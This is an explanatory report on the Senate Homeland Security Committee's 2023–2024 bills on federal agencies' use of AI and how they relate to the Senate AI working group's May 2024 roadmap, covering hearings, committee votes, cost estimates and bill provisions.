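# The Senate's 2024 AI roadmap and the Homeland Security Committee's bills on federal use of AI

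## How the committee works and the two AI bills it approved in 2023

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles bills on how the United States government runs its agencies. In 2023 and 2024 it worked on three bills about artificial intelligence in those agencies. The AI Leadership Training Act would have required AI training for federal managers and supervisors. The AI LEAD Act would have written into law the post of chief AI officer, the official in each agency responsible for its use of AI. The PREPARED for AI Act would have set rules for how agencies buy and use AI systems.

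In May 2024 a separate working group of four senators, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI legislation. By then the committee had approved the first two of its three bills. The roadmap names none of the three, although people often describe it as an endorsement of them.

### The committee and its leaders

Senate rules divide bills among committees by subject. *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), the Senate committee's account of two years of its work, reprints the list of subjects assigned to it. The list includes the federal civil service, government information, the organization of the executive branch, the census, the Postal Service, and the pay, classification and benefits of federal employees. The list does not include private companies that build AI, and a bill to regulate them would ordinarily go to another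 committee, such as Commerce. All three AI bills therefore place their duties on federal agencies.

Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the committee during the 118th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2023. A chairman largely decides which bills the committee takes up and when. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, led the committee's minority members as ranking member. The majority held eight seats and the Republicans seven, so Peters could win a party-line vote, but a bill that passed that way would have had poor prospects in the full Senate.

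### From introduction to law

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. If the chairman schedules it, the committee considers it at a business meeting, or "markup", where members propose and vote on amendments. The sponsor often offers a "substitute", usually written after talks with the other party, that replaces the bill's whole text. The committee then votes on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. If the vote succeeds, the bill has been "ordered reported".

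After the committee approves a bill, staff write a report that explains it and includes a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan office that serves Congress. The bill is "reported" to the full Senate only when the chairman files it. It then receives a number on the Senate calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor. Months can pass between the committee's vote and the filing, and a bill on the calendar is not guaranteed a floor vote.

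Most small bills that pass the Senate do so by unanimous consent. The party leaders' staff circulate the bill to all 100 offices, and if nobody objects, the Senate passes it in moments without debate. A single senator can block this by telling the leadership of an objection, known as a hold. The majority leader can still bring the bill to the floor, but ending debate on a contested bill requires 60 votes, and the whole process can take several days that leaders reserve for nominations, spending bills and major legislation. One determined opponent can therefore often stop a small bill, or win changes to it in exchange for letting it pass.

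The Senate's business on July 26, 2023 illustrates the difference. According to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's log of the day's proceedings, *Wednesday, July 26, 2023* (2023), senators passed a renewal of the Missing Children Assistance Act by voice vote. They were scheduled to vote that evening on amendments to the annual defense bill, each of which needed 60 votes. The next day, Schumer said the Senate had voted on 19 amendments and had at least eight more to come (Congressional Record, 2023).

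Congress has passed the defense bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than six decades, so a measure included in it is very likely to become law. Sponsors of small bills on many other subjects try to have their text added when they cannot get floor time. The negotiators of the final version usually consult the chairman and ranking member of the committee responsible for each addition, in both chambers. A ranking member who dislikes a bill can therefore obstruct it both on the floor and in the defense negotiations.

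The House must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and all of this must happen before the two-year Congress ends. Otherwise, the bill lapses. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning.

Most bills referred to the committee needed its approval to become law, but approval was a weak predictor of enactment. During the 118th Congress, 450 Senate bills and 118 House bills went to the committee and 97 became law, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Of those 97, 68 only named post offices. Peters wrote 72 of the bills that the committee sent to the floor. Eleven of his bills became law on their own, and some provisions also passed inside larger packages.

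### What the law already required

Congress had passed two laws on federal use of AI in 2022, and both bear on the later bills. The AI Training Act, which President Biden signed that October, created a training program for federal employees who buy AI technologies. Peters co-sponsored it, as MeriTalk's *AI Holds Great Promise, Potential Peril, Sen. Peters Says* noted the following March. (MeriTalk is a trade publication that covers government technology.)

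Congress passed the second law, the Advancing American AI Act, in December 2022 as part of that year's defense bill. It required agencies to keep inventories of the ways they use AI. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to find ways to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data.

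Neither law put one official in charge of AI at each agency. The training law covered the people who buy AI systems but left out most of those who decide how to use them. The two 2023 bills addressed these gaps.

### The hearings of March and May 2023

Peters opened a series of hearings on AI on March 8, 2023, with a session on its risks and opportunities. The witnesses were Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group; Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University; and Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, they warned that some developers disclose little about how their algorithms work and that results can be biased when nobody checks them. Peters argued that the government needed the talent, training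 and technology to keep the country's lead in AI as China invested heavily.

The May 16 hearing covered the government's use of AI. Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, told members that agencies were already using AI to provide services, assess security threats and automate routine work. The five witnesses included the chief data scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho foundation. They discussed how an agency can check that an algorithm is accurate before using it, and whether the law should require agencies to meet set standards as they buy more of these tools.

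Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, spoke most directly about the bill the committee would take up the next day. According to MeriTalk's *Experts*, a news report on the session, Ho called the difficulty of getting technical talent into the federal workforce the biggest single obstacle to effective regulation. Sawlani of the Software & Information Industry Association observed that most attention that day went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was testifying.

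The committee's account of its work presents Peters's AI bills as a response to what members learned at the hearings. That can be only partly true of the AI Leadership Training Act, which Peters introduced on May 11, after the March hearing but five days before the one on government use. The committee's report on the bill traces it to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that had warned in 2021, before either hearing, about agencies relying on contractors for all their digital expertise.

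### The AI Leadership Training Act

Peters wrote the bill, S. 1564, with Mike Braun, a Republican from Indiana. *Committee Passes Peters and Braun Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Artificial Intelligence Training*, from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, describes the bill as building on the 2022 law for federal buyers.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, would have run the program. Under the version the committee approved, the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), OPM would have had 18 months to set up the program and would then have provided training every year. It could have built the program itself, arranged for others to provide it, or counted suitable courses that agencies already ran. The training was for supervisors, who direct other employees, and management officials, who shape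 an agency's policies, as federal labor law defines both groups. OPM or the head of an agency could have added other employees.

The bill required the course to teach managers, at a minimum, what AI is, how different types work, what benefits and risks it brings, and how it can fail. The course also had to explain the role of data, including the danger of training a system on data that do not represent the people it will affect. It had to cover ways to reduce risk, the need to keep refining a system after it goes into use, and what an organization must have in place before adopting one. The broader purpose was for managers to know the government's requirements for buying, testing and auditing AI.

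OPM would have had to update the course at least every two years, measure participation and take account of feedback. The program would have ended ten years after enactment. The bill included no test for managers and no penalty for skipping the training, so its effect would have depended a good deal on how seriously OPM and the agencies took it.

The committee changed the bill before voting on it. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), the written report that accompanied the bill, the committee attributes a late round of changes to negotiations with Paul. The revised bill:

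- gave OPM 18 months to start the program, where the original had allowed one year;
- added a topic on the risks that federal use of AI, including for censorship and surveillance, poses to the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches;
- added the risk of bias on the part of AI developers;
- gave OPM 14 days to answer if Congress asked what materials the course used and which organizations had prepared it.

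The original bill called for training on AI that is "reliable, safe, trustworthy, and fair", but the revised text dropped the word "fair". The report contains no comment on the deletion.

Three Republicans who had asked for these concessions, Rick Scott, Paul and Ron Johnson, still opposed the bill. They are credited with modifications in the file name of the committee's revised text of the *AI Leadership Training Act*.

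When the committee met on May 17, 2023, Paul offered an amendment that would have required GAO to examine all censorship and surveillance activities at the Department of Homeland Security. It failed 6 to 9, and Mitt Romney of Utah was the only Republican to vote against it. The committee then voted 9 to 1 to report the bill, with Paul opposed.

That result makes the bill look less divisive than it was. Absent senators could leave proxy votes, which counted on amendments but were only recorded on the final vote. Two absent senators supported the bill by proxy and three opposed it. Including them, the vote was 11 to 4, with three of the committee's Republicans in favor and four against. This was respectable support for a bill with a Democratic sponsor, but several senators might still have objected to passing it by unanimous consent.

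The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1564, AI Leadership Training Act* (June 2023) estimated that the bill would cost $10 million over 2023–2028. That total covered technology and the five full-time employees CBO expected OPM to need to create and manage the program. Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

In July, a House committee approved a cheaper bill with a similar aim, the AI Training Expansion Act, which would have extended the 2022 law beyond the staff who buy goods and services. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) estimated its cost at $5 million over the same years. The two chambers would have had to reconcile their different texts before either could become law.

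Peters filed the committee's report on the Senate bill on November 2, 2023, more than five months after the vote, and the bill then went onto the Senate calendar as number 234. The budget analysts had assumed that Congress would enact the bill by the end of September.

### The AI LEAD Act

Peters introduced the second bill, the AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act (S. 2293), on July 13, 2023, with John Cornyn, a Republican from Texas. It dealt with who is in charge of AI, while the training bill dealt with what managers know about it.

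The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2024) would have given every agency head 45 days to designate a chief AI officer. The officer would have promoted useful applications of AI and controlled its risks. Controlling risks included sorting the agency's uses of AI by level of risk, reviewing systems already in operation for potential harm, and giving guidance on uses the agency should avoid. The bill also required accountability for systems whose flawed or biased decisions would affect individuals.

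Several provisions aimed to make the post influential. At the 24 largest agencies, the officer had to be an executive ranked above GS-15, the top grade of the government's general pay scale. Every agency had to give its officer a significant role in budget and purchasing decisions about AI. An agency that chose somebody who was not already a full-time employee had to explain the choice to GAO.

The officers of the 24 large agencies would have sat on a Chief AI Officers Council, which the director of OMB would have set up within 90 days and chaired. The council would have shared good practice, tracked the costs and benefits of AI across government, and checked that agencies followed the rules, including the existing requirement to publish their uses of AI. It would also have helped OMB write guidance on uses of AI that the whole government should rule out.

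Within each large agency, a board of senior officials would have coordinated AI work across departments such as technology, purchasing, personnel, privacy and civil rights. The chief AI officer would have chaired the board, even though the agency's deputy head would also have been a member. The bill also required the head of every agency to write an AI strategy covering 13 items, including who oversees AI at the agency, where the agency uses it or expects to, how the agency will prevent discrimination by algorithms, and what protections it will demand from private suppliers.

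The committee weakened the boards in the bill Peters introduced but strengthened the council. The original bill called the boards "governance boards" and required them to "coordinate and govern" AI issues. The committee renamed them "coordination boards," removed their power to govern, and replaced their fixed membership with a list of people who "may" belong. Peters had first described the council mainly as a place for agencies to coordinate and exchange ideas. The committee added duties to oversee compliance and to look for harm in systems already running.

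The committee approved the bill on July 26, 2023, by 10 votes to 2. *Business Meeting on July 19 and July 26, 2023*, the chief clerk's record (Kilbride, 2023), lists Paul and Roger Marshall of Kansas as the opponents. The three Republicans who voted in favor were Romney, Scott and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Scott and Hawley had registered opposition to the training bill in May, while Marshall had supported it. Paul was the only Republican on the committee to oppose both bills in person.

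Paul's stated reason, according to MeriTalk, was that agencies should not get new funds to create these positions, though he said the bill "seems like a good idea on the surface." Paul, the ranking member, proposed an amendment that would make the law expire after two years. Republicans had prepared 13 amendments but put only this one to a vote, and it lost 5 to 10.

It is unclear how much new money the chief AI officer posts would have needed. The original bill told agencies to "hire or designate" an officer, but the committee's version said only "designate", which suggests giving the title to an existing employee. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 2293, AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023) estimated a cost of $11 million over 2023–2028. Of this, $10 million was for running the council, with a staff of five, and $1 million was for the strategies and reports. The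 estimate has no separate line for the officers' salaries. But the job was large, and an agency that took all of its duties seriously might well have needed more staff than the estimate allowed for.

Paul did not get the two-year limit, but the committee's text was already tighter than the original, which would have lasted ten years. It required OMB to issue a new directive on AI leadership within five years, and the law would lapse 90 days after the directive was issued. MeriTalk described this as a five-year limit, but the law would have stayed in force if OMB had never issued the directive.

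The committee did not file this bill until September 2024, long after President Biden had ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers. But it had approved both bills by July 26, 2023, ten weeks after it approved the first. Schumer's working group did not hold the first of its AI Insight Forums, the closed meetings with outside experts that preceded its roadmap, until September 2023.

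## The AI Insight Forums and what the May 2024 roadmap said about federal use of AI

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group consisted of Schumer (D-NY), Mike Rounds (R-SD), Martin Heinrich (D-NM), and Todd Young (R-IN). Peters was not a member. The group was informal and could not mark up bills or send them to the floor.

### Why Schumer formed the working group

Schumer doubted that ordinary hearings could prepare the Senate to legislate on AI. In remarks prepared for a June 2023 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, he argued that Congress had almost no legislative history on AI and that even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He said that if senators took turns questioning witnesses for five minutes each, the technology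 would change before they could act. He instead proposed a series of AI Insight Forums, where developers, scientists, advocates and skeptics would debate in one room.

In the same speech, Schumer said committees must remain the "key drivers" of Congress's response. He named five chairs he would rely on, including Peters, and said he had asked the committee chairs a week earlier to look for common ground with Republicans.

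The Senate took some time to settle who would write the bills. Rounds had floated a wide-ranging bill modeled on the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023), and Schumer's June speech promised hard work on "comprehensive legislation". By January 2024, Young expected the committees to take charge, a departure from the original plans, according to The Washington Times (2024). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that Schumer said in early May that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan".

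In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the four senators wrote that they had aimed from the outset to complement the work of committees. Schumer's June speech supports that claim, but it also shows that he hoped for a larger bill.

### How the forums worked

The working group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. It then held nine forums on six days between September 13 and December 6. More than 150 experts from AI companies, their suppliers, universities, unions and civil rights groups took part. The forums were closed to the public, but the group's four senators, who moderated them, invited all their colleagues and relevant Senate staff.

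More than 60 senators came to the first forum, where the speakers included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. According to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), Schumer asked everybody in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. This agreement was very general and did not commit anyone to a particular bill.

Senators could not question the executives directly, and several objected. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts complained that her colleagues were sitting there without asking questions. Hawley, a Republican member of Peters's committee, wanted the executives to testify in open hearings. The Washington Times reported that he declined to attend and called the event a "giant cocktail party" for large technology companies. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic member of the committee, found the session useful but hoped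 the participants would repeat their views in public and under oath.

None of the nine forums focused on the government's own use of AI, but the subject came up in several. At the forum on high-impact uses, which covered immigration and criminal justice among other areas, some participants wanted developers or users to test such systems for effects on civil rights and public safety before deployment. At the forum on elections and democracy, participants noted that AI could increase trust in government if it improved public services and made them easier to reach. The workforce forum covered training employees and consulting them about new technology, although the working group's summary refers to employers in general.

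The last forum, on national security, was mostly about defense. Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, was the only union representative there. He raised concerns about the use of AI throughout the Defense Department and other federal agencies, according to the union.

Some of the people who testified at Peters's hearings also attended the forums. Givens and Venkatasubramanian, who had testified in March 2023, attended the forum on innovation in October. Devaki Raj, a former AI executive who testified in September, attended the one on national security. The hearings have public transcripts, but the main public record of the forums is the participants' written statements and a paragraph on each forum in the roadmap.

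### Peters's part in the process

Bordelon (2023) reported in *Big idea*, a July profile for Politico, that Peters did not know how Schumer had chosen the other three members of the working group. Peters said that he and his staff were in regular contact with Schumer and the group, and that Schumer was committed to passing Peters's bills on federal use of AI during that Congress.

Bordelon paraphrased these remarks, so Peters's exact words are not available. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reprinted long extracts from the profile in its *ICYMI*, but left this passage out. In his June speech, Schumer had named Peters as a chairman he would rely on, but did not mention any of Peters's bills.

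It is unclear whether Peters attended any of the forums. He told Axios, for its report on the first one, that government needed to act "a whole lot faster than it ever has". The article does not report that he attended, although he may well have been among the 60 or more senators there. The roadmap's appendix lists only outside participants. No available source shows him at the other eight forums or records anything he said at any of the nine.

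The morning after the first forum, Peters chaired a hearing on how the government buys AI. His opening statement, transcribed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), described his two 2023 bills but did not mention the forum. He said agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. He argued that the government could therefore use its purchasing rules to shape standards across the private sector.

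Two witnesses at that hearing discussed ideas that reappeared in the roadmap eight months later. Rayid Ghani, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended common purchasing requirements for AI, which he said did not yet exist. William Roberts, who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said an agency could build responsible use into a contract by weighing each supplier's approach to it when choosing the winner, then testing the system to judge whether the supplier had met its terms.

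Peters was already planning a bill on the subject. He had told Bordelon in July 2023 that he wanted to overhaul federal procurement and that the proposal might be "broader than just AI systems". In January 2024 he called AI procurement a major priority for the committee and said it was looking at reforms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024).

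How Peters received the roadmap is unclear. No public reaction from him is readily found, though he may have made one.

### What the roadmap said about federal agencies

The roadmap is 31 pages long, and much of it lists participants and summarizes the forums. It discusses the government's own use of AI under other headings rather than in a separate chapter. In some passages the senators supported a policy, in others they encouraged committees to consider or review one, and in a few they only recognized an opportunity.

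The roadmap's firmest passage on civilian agencies concerns procurement. The senators wrote that when the government buys AI systems, it "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of them in line with the relevant standards. They also supported faster purchasing of AI and other software that had met those standards. Elsewhere they asked committees to consider using procurement to promote methods of testing for risk, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

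The PREPARED for AI Act, which Peters introduced 27 days later, had provisions similar to both ideas. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the bill would have required agencies to assess and address risks before buying an AI system, and it would have created pilot programs to try more flexible ways of purchasing. But the senators had proposed faster purchasing for products that met a standard, while the bill's pilots would have tested the purchasing methods themselves.

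The working group asked committees to consider a ban on using AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and treating them better or worse accordingly. It contrasted the ban with practice in China and did not limit it to federal agencies. The PREPARED for AI Act would have imposed such a ban only on agencies.

The senators also wanted committees to review whether other uses of AI should be banned or tightly limited. This resembles the AI LEAD Act's plan for guidance on uses the government should rule out. The roadmap also supports "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", if necessary. That passage is about gaps in existing law and the information regulators need to enforce it, so it only loosely parallels the PREPARED for AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses.

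**Training federal employees.** The working group recognized AI's promise for improving public services, along with the "upskilling of existing federal employees". This is the closest passage to the AI Leadership Training Act, but the overlap is small. The bill covered supervisors and managers, while the senators referred to employees in general. More importantly, the senators did not ask any committee to write or pass a bill on training civilian federal staff, though in the same chapter they encouraged legislation on training private-sector workers.

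The senators wanted committees to look for ways to recruit and retain AI specialists through existing routes into government, such as the U.S. Digital Service (a team of technologists who work with agencies) and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. Neither of the Homeland Security Committee's 2023 bills was a recruitment measure.

The roadmap called for committees to explore how agencies could consider the views of federal employees, affected members of the public and experts when developing or using AI systems. The AI LEAD Act's coordination boards of senior officials were a narrower form of consultation.

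The senators also asked committees to review how much agencies must tell their own employees about new workplace technology such as AI. In June 2023, the Homeland Security Committee had approved a related Peters bill, the Transparent Automated Governance Act, which dealt with what agencies tell the public rather than their employees. According to Bordelon, it would have required agencies to be open about their use of AI and given people a way to appeal if they believed an automated system had wronged them. The roadmap does not name this bill either.

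The working group wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, and proposed emergency funding to close the gap with current spending. Its funding list included modernizing the federal government, including with computer systems that could run AI, and using new technology to find inefficiencies in federal law, rules and procurement programs. The Homeland Security Committee's two 2023 bills would have cost a tiny fraction of that annual sum.

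The senators went into more detail about the military and the intelligence agencies. They encouraged career paths and training programs for AI specialists, faster security clearances and more computing staff at the Defense Department. These recommendations also concern federal use of AI, but they are mainly the responsibility of other committees.

The roadmap neither calls for chief AI officers nor uses the term. The working group did not explain why, but it may have seen little need to raise the matter because President Biden had already ordered agencies to appoint such officers. However, the AI LEAD Act would have put the posts into law, which a later president could not undo by order.

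### The bills the roadmap names

The roadmap names six bills that were then before Congress, in two cases supporting only one section:

| Measure | Subject | What the working group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2714, the CREATE AI Act | A national resource giving researchers and students access to computing tools for AI | Congress to pass it and fund the resource |
| S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act (section 202) | "Grand challenge" programs, similar to prize competitions, for difficult AI problems | Funding for programs of this kind |
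| S. 4236, the AI Grand Challenges Act | The same type of program | Funding for programs of this kind |
| S. 2330, the Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Use of federal small-business loans for software and cloud services | Committees to clarify that the loans cover these costs |
| S. 2138, the Workforce DATA Act | Statistics on how automation affects jobs | The group was "encouraged by" the bill |
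| S. 3050 (section 3) | A study of gaps in financial regulation of AI | The group supported the section |

None of the committee's three bills is on this list. Two could have been included, since the committee had approved them in 2023, but Peters had not yet introduced the third, the PREPARED for AI Act.

At most, the working group backed parts of the committee's program in general terms. It most clearly supported the ideas behind the procurement bill, gave weak support to management training, and did not endorse the central idea of the AI LEAD Act.

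Peters did sponsor one bill on the list. LegiScan's *Workforce DATA Act* (2023) lists him and Young as the sponsors of S. 2138, which would have had the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure jobs lost to automation, new jobs created and changes in the skills employers want. The bill would not have changed how agencies use AI, and the Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024), a summary for the university's researchers, identified Peters as the Homeland Security chairman when it listed the bill among the roadmap's recommendations. A reader could easily think the working group had endorsed a bill from Peters's committee.

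### Schumer's speech and the reaction

Schumer presented the roadmap on the Senate floor on May 15, 2024. He described it as a foundation for committee chairs and ranking members, and told the Senate that "it is the committees that do the legislating" (Congressional Record, 2024). He hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year, without making bills that were ready wait for others. He said that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum.

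Schumer then listed committees that were already at work. He said the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee was "considering how to leverage AI in the Federal workforce." He did not mention Peters or the two bills on federal management of AI that the committee had already approved. He was evidently willing to endorse particular bills, since in the same speech he strongly supported three election bills that the Rules Committee was considering that day and praised its chair, Amy Klobuchar.

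Industry groups generally liked the roadmap, but most civil society groups did not. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses the day after its release. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended the roadmap. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a research institute, welcomed the emphasis on innovation but wanted Congress to do more to speed up AI adoption, including in the public sector.

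Many critics found the roadmap vague. Janet Haven, who leads the research institute Data & Society, called it a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the forums as a stalling tactic that had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process.

Some of the criticism was about federal use. Venkatasubramanian criticized the working group for not building on President Biden's executive order and OMB's guidance to agencies. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the senators wanted more money for AI in defense and national security but proposed almost no binding safeguards for surveillance, watchlists or searches of travelers at the border.

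The senators anticipated complaints about omissions and wrote in the introduction that the roadmap was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". A bill's absence from the roadmap is therefore not evidence that they opposed it. The disclaimer is a weaker answer to the charge of vagueness, which was mostly about the proposals they included.

Opinion on leaving the bills to committees was also mixed. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the senators were "punting" the work. Givens thought it "a good thing" that committees were starting to act, but found their progress slow and diffuse. She thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help pass the protections they had described. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted Schumer to move the bills that were already pending.

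## The PREPARED for AI Act and the end of the 118th Congress

Peters introduced the PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) on June 11, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina. The bill grew out of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's September 2023 hearing on how the government buys AI. According to the committee's *Peters Convenes Hearing to Examine How Federal Government Purchases Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Peters said at the hearing that agencies had to be ready to deal with privacy concerns, such as companies using federal data to train commercial models. He also wanted agencies to evaluate AI systems throughout the buying process and keep overseeing them afterwards. The bill had rules on all of these points.

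Tillis did not sit on the committee, and neither did Mike Braun or John Cornyn, the Republican sponsors of the two 2023 bills. So Peters could call the new bill bipartisan without being sure of any Republican vote in committee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill* lists the Center for Democracy and Technology and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, among the bill's first supporters. IBM had joined them by the time the committee voted.

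In *Senators Introduce Bill for AI Procurement and Use by Federal Agencies* (2024), the law firm Mintz saw some chance of progress, citing the bill's bipartisan sponsorship and reports of a committee vote that summer.

### What the bill required

The committee approved a rewritten text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, which applied most of the new duties to "high risk" uses of AI. For example, an agency might want to buy a tool that screens applications for disability benefits and recommends which ones to reject.

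The agency's chief AI officer would first have decided whether this use was high risk. It would have qualified if the tool's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's rights or access to important services. The listed services included healthcare, public housing and social services. Decisions that could substantially affect safety also counted. A benefits tool would very likely have met the test, but because the bill did not define "principal basis", an agency could have argued that its staff made the decisions and the tool only sorted the files.

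After classifying the tool as high risk, the agency would have considered whether it needed further assessments of the tool's effects on privacy, civil rights, accessibility and other areas. It would also have had to explain the classification in its inventory of AI uses, in terms a reasonable person could understand.

The next step was the contract. From one year after enactment, an agency could not have bought AI for a high-risk use without terms that required the supplier to:

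- disclose the tool's intended purpose and potential risks;
- report adverse outcomes, such as the wrongful denial of a benefit, and explain what caused them;
- keep non-public government data separate from other data;
- follow the current AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency;
- provide documentation, including the types of data used in training and the tool's known limitations.

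The contract also had to provide for continued testing and protect the government's rights to its data, including against unauthorized use to train commercial products.

Starting 18 months after enactment, the agency would have had to test the tool in a real-world setting before relying on it. The agency would also have set rules for human involvement and for telling applicants, in plain language, about decisions that AI helped make. Staff would have needed training on when to override the tool and how to avoid relying on it too much. The agency would have had to consult affected communities, but only "if appropriate".

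The agency would then have judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If they did not, the bill said only that the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use, and did not expressly forbid the agency to go ahead. This was a weak point in an otherwise detailed set of duties, although the agency would have had to show its reasoning to Congress or OMB on request.

Once the tool was running, the chief AI officer would have overseen continued testing, kept a procedure for shutting it down, and, at least once a year, reviewed the agency's efforts to reduce risk. If the agency found that the tool had wrongly rejected applicants, it would normally have had to notify the supplier and work with it on a remedy. The bill did not give those applicants a right to appeal, but Peters's separate Transparent Automated Governance Act dealt with appeals.

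The bill would have let an agency head, or a deputy chosen for the task, waive any of the duties that applied before deployment by finding in writing that the duty would increase risks overall, unacceptably impede critical operations, or harm national security. The agency would have had to send the waiver to Congress and OMB within 15 days. The waiver would have expired after one year, and the agency would then have had to comply or stop using the tool.

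The bill also applied the same section to systems already in use, with a deadline of 270 days after enactment. It is unclear how that deadline fitted with the 18-month start date for testing.

**Banned uses.** The bill would have banned agencies from using AI to infer emotions from facial features, or to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinion from biometric data and act against people on that basis. It made an exception for estimating age in investigations of child sexual abuse. It would also have banned social scoring that might lead to discrimination.

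Two voluntary pilot programs would have let agencies try more flexible ways of buying technology, including products other than AI. Under the first, suppliers would have spent up to a year proving that an idea was feasible and up to another year testing it on a small scale before the agency paid for full use. No contract could have exceeded $25 million. The second would have covered research and prototypes, with a limit of $10 million per contract. Both programs would have ended five years after the government updated its purchasing rules.

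The bill would have expanded the inventories agencies already had to keep under the Advancing American AI Act. Each agency would have disclosed whether it had built or bought a system, how risky it considered the use, and what types of data went into training a high-risk system. It would also have published the number of uses it was withholding as classified or sensitive, with an unclassified summary of each. GAO would have checked the agencies' classifications every year for five years.

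### How the bill overlapped with the AI LEAD Act

The PREPARED for AI Act included the AI LEAD Act's three main institutions: the chief AI officers, their council and the boards at large agencies. Starting 120 days after enactment, it would have barred an agency from developing or buying any AI until the agency had named its officer and, if required, formed its board.

The PREPARED for AI Act differed from the AI LEAD Act in its details. Each agency's deputy head would have chaired its board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board would also have had the power to "govern" AI issues, which the committee had removed from the AI LEAD Act a year earlier. But the new bill did not require the chief AI officer to rank above GS-15, and it left out the 13-item agency strategies.

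The new bill overlapped less with the AI Leadership Training Act. It required training for staff who worked with high-risk systems and made agency heads responsible for developing a workforce that understood AI, but it did not create a course for all federal managers.

### The July 31 vote

The committee had the bill on its agenda for July 24 but did not reach it, according to Kilbride's *Business Meeting on July 24, 2024* (2024). It took up the bill a week later and adopted a substitute from Peters without objection.

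*Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's written report, describes the substitute as focusing more narrowly on high-risk uses. The substitute also added protections for competition from small businesses and called for a report on how to speed up extremely low-risk uses.

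Comparison with the original, the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), shows that Peters had made several other concessions:

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulatory agencies | Covered | Excluded |
| OMB's role | Ensure that agencies comply within a year | "Facilitate" compliance |
| Suspending a risky system | Contract gives the agency a right to suspend it | Contract provides that the agency "may consider" suspending it |
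| Denied benefits | Any denial to an eligible person is an adverse incident | The denial must be "wrongful" |
| Update of federal purchasing rules | Within 1 year | Within 15 months |

All seven Republicans opposed even the narrower text, which the committee approved by 8 to 3. Paul, James Lankford and Rick Scott voted against it, and Ron Johnson, Mitt Romney, Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall registered their opposition by proxy.

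This much opposition was unusual for that meeting. The committee approved 18 bills that day, not counting those naming post offices. *Business Meeting on July 24 & 31, 2024* (Kilbride, 2024) shows that none of the other 17 drew more than one vote against from the members present. Paul had filed seven amendments to the PREPARED for AI Act and Lankford two, but neither offered any.

The opponents did not explain their votes at the meeting. A transcript accompanying a Forbes video shows that Peters invited members to speak on the bill and nobody did. A few minutes earlier, Paul had said that the bills the committee had passed that year would cost $10.5 billion in total, and had given cost as a main reason for opposing "several of these bills", without saying which ones.

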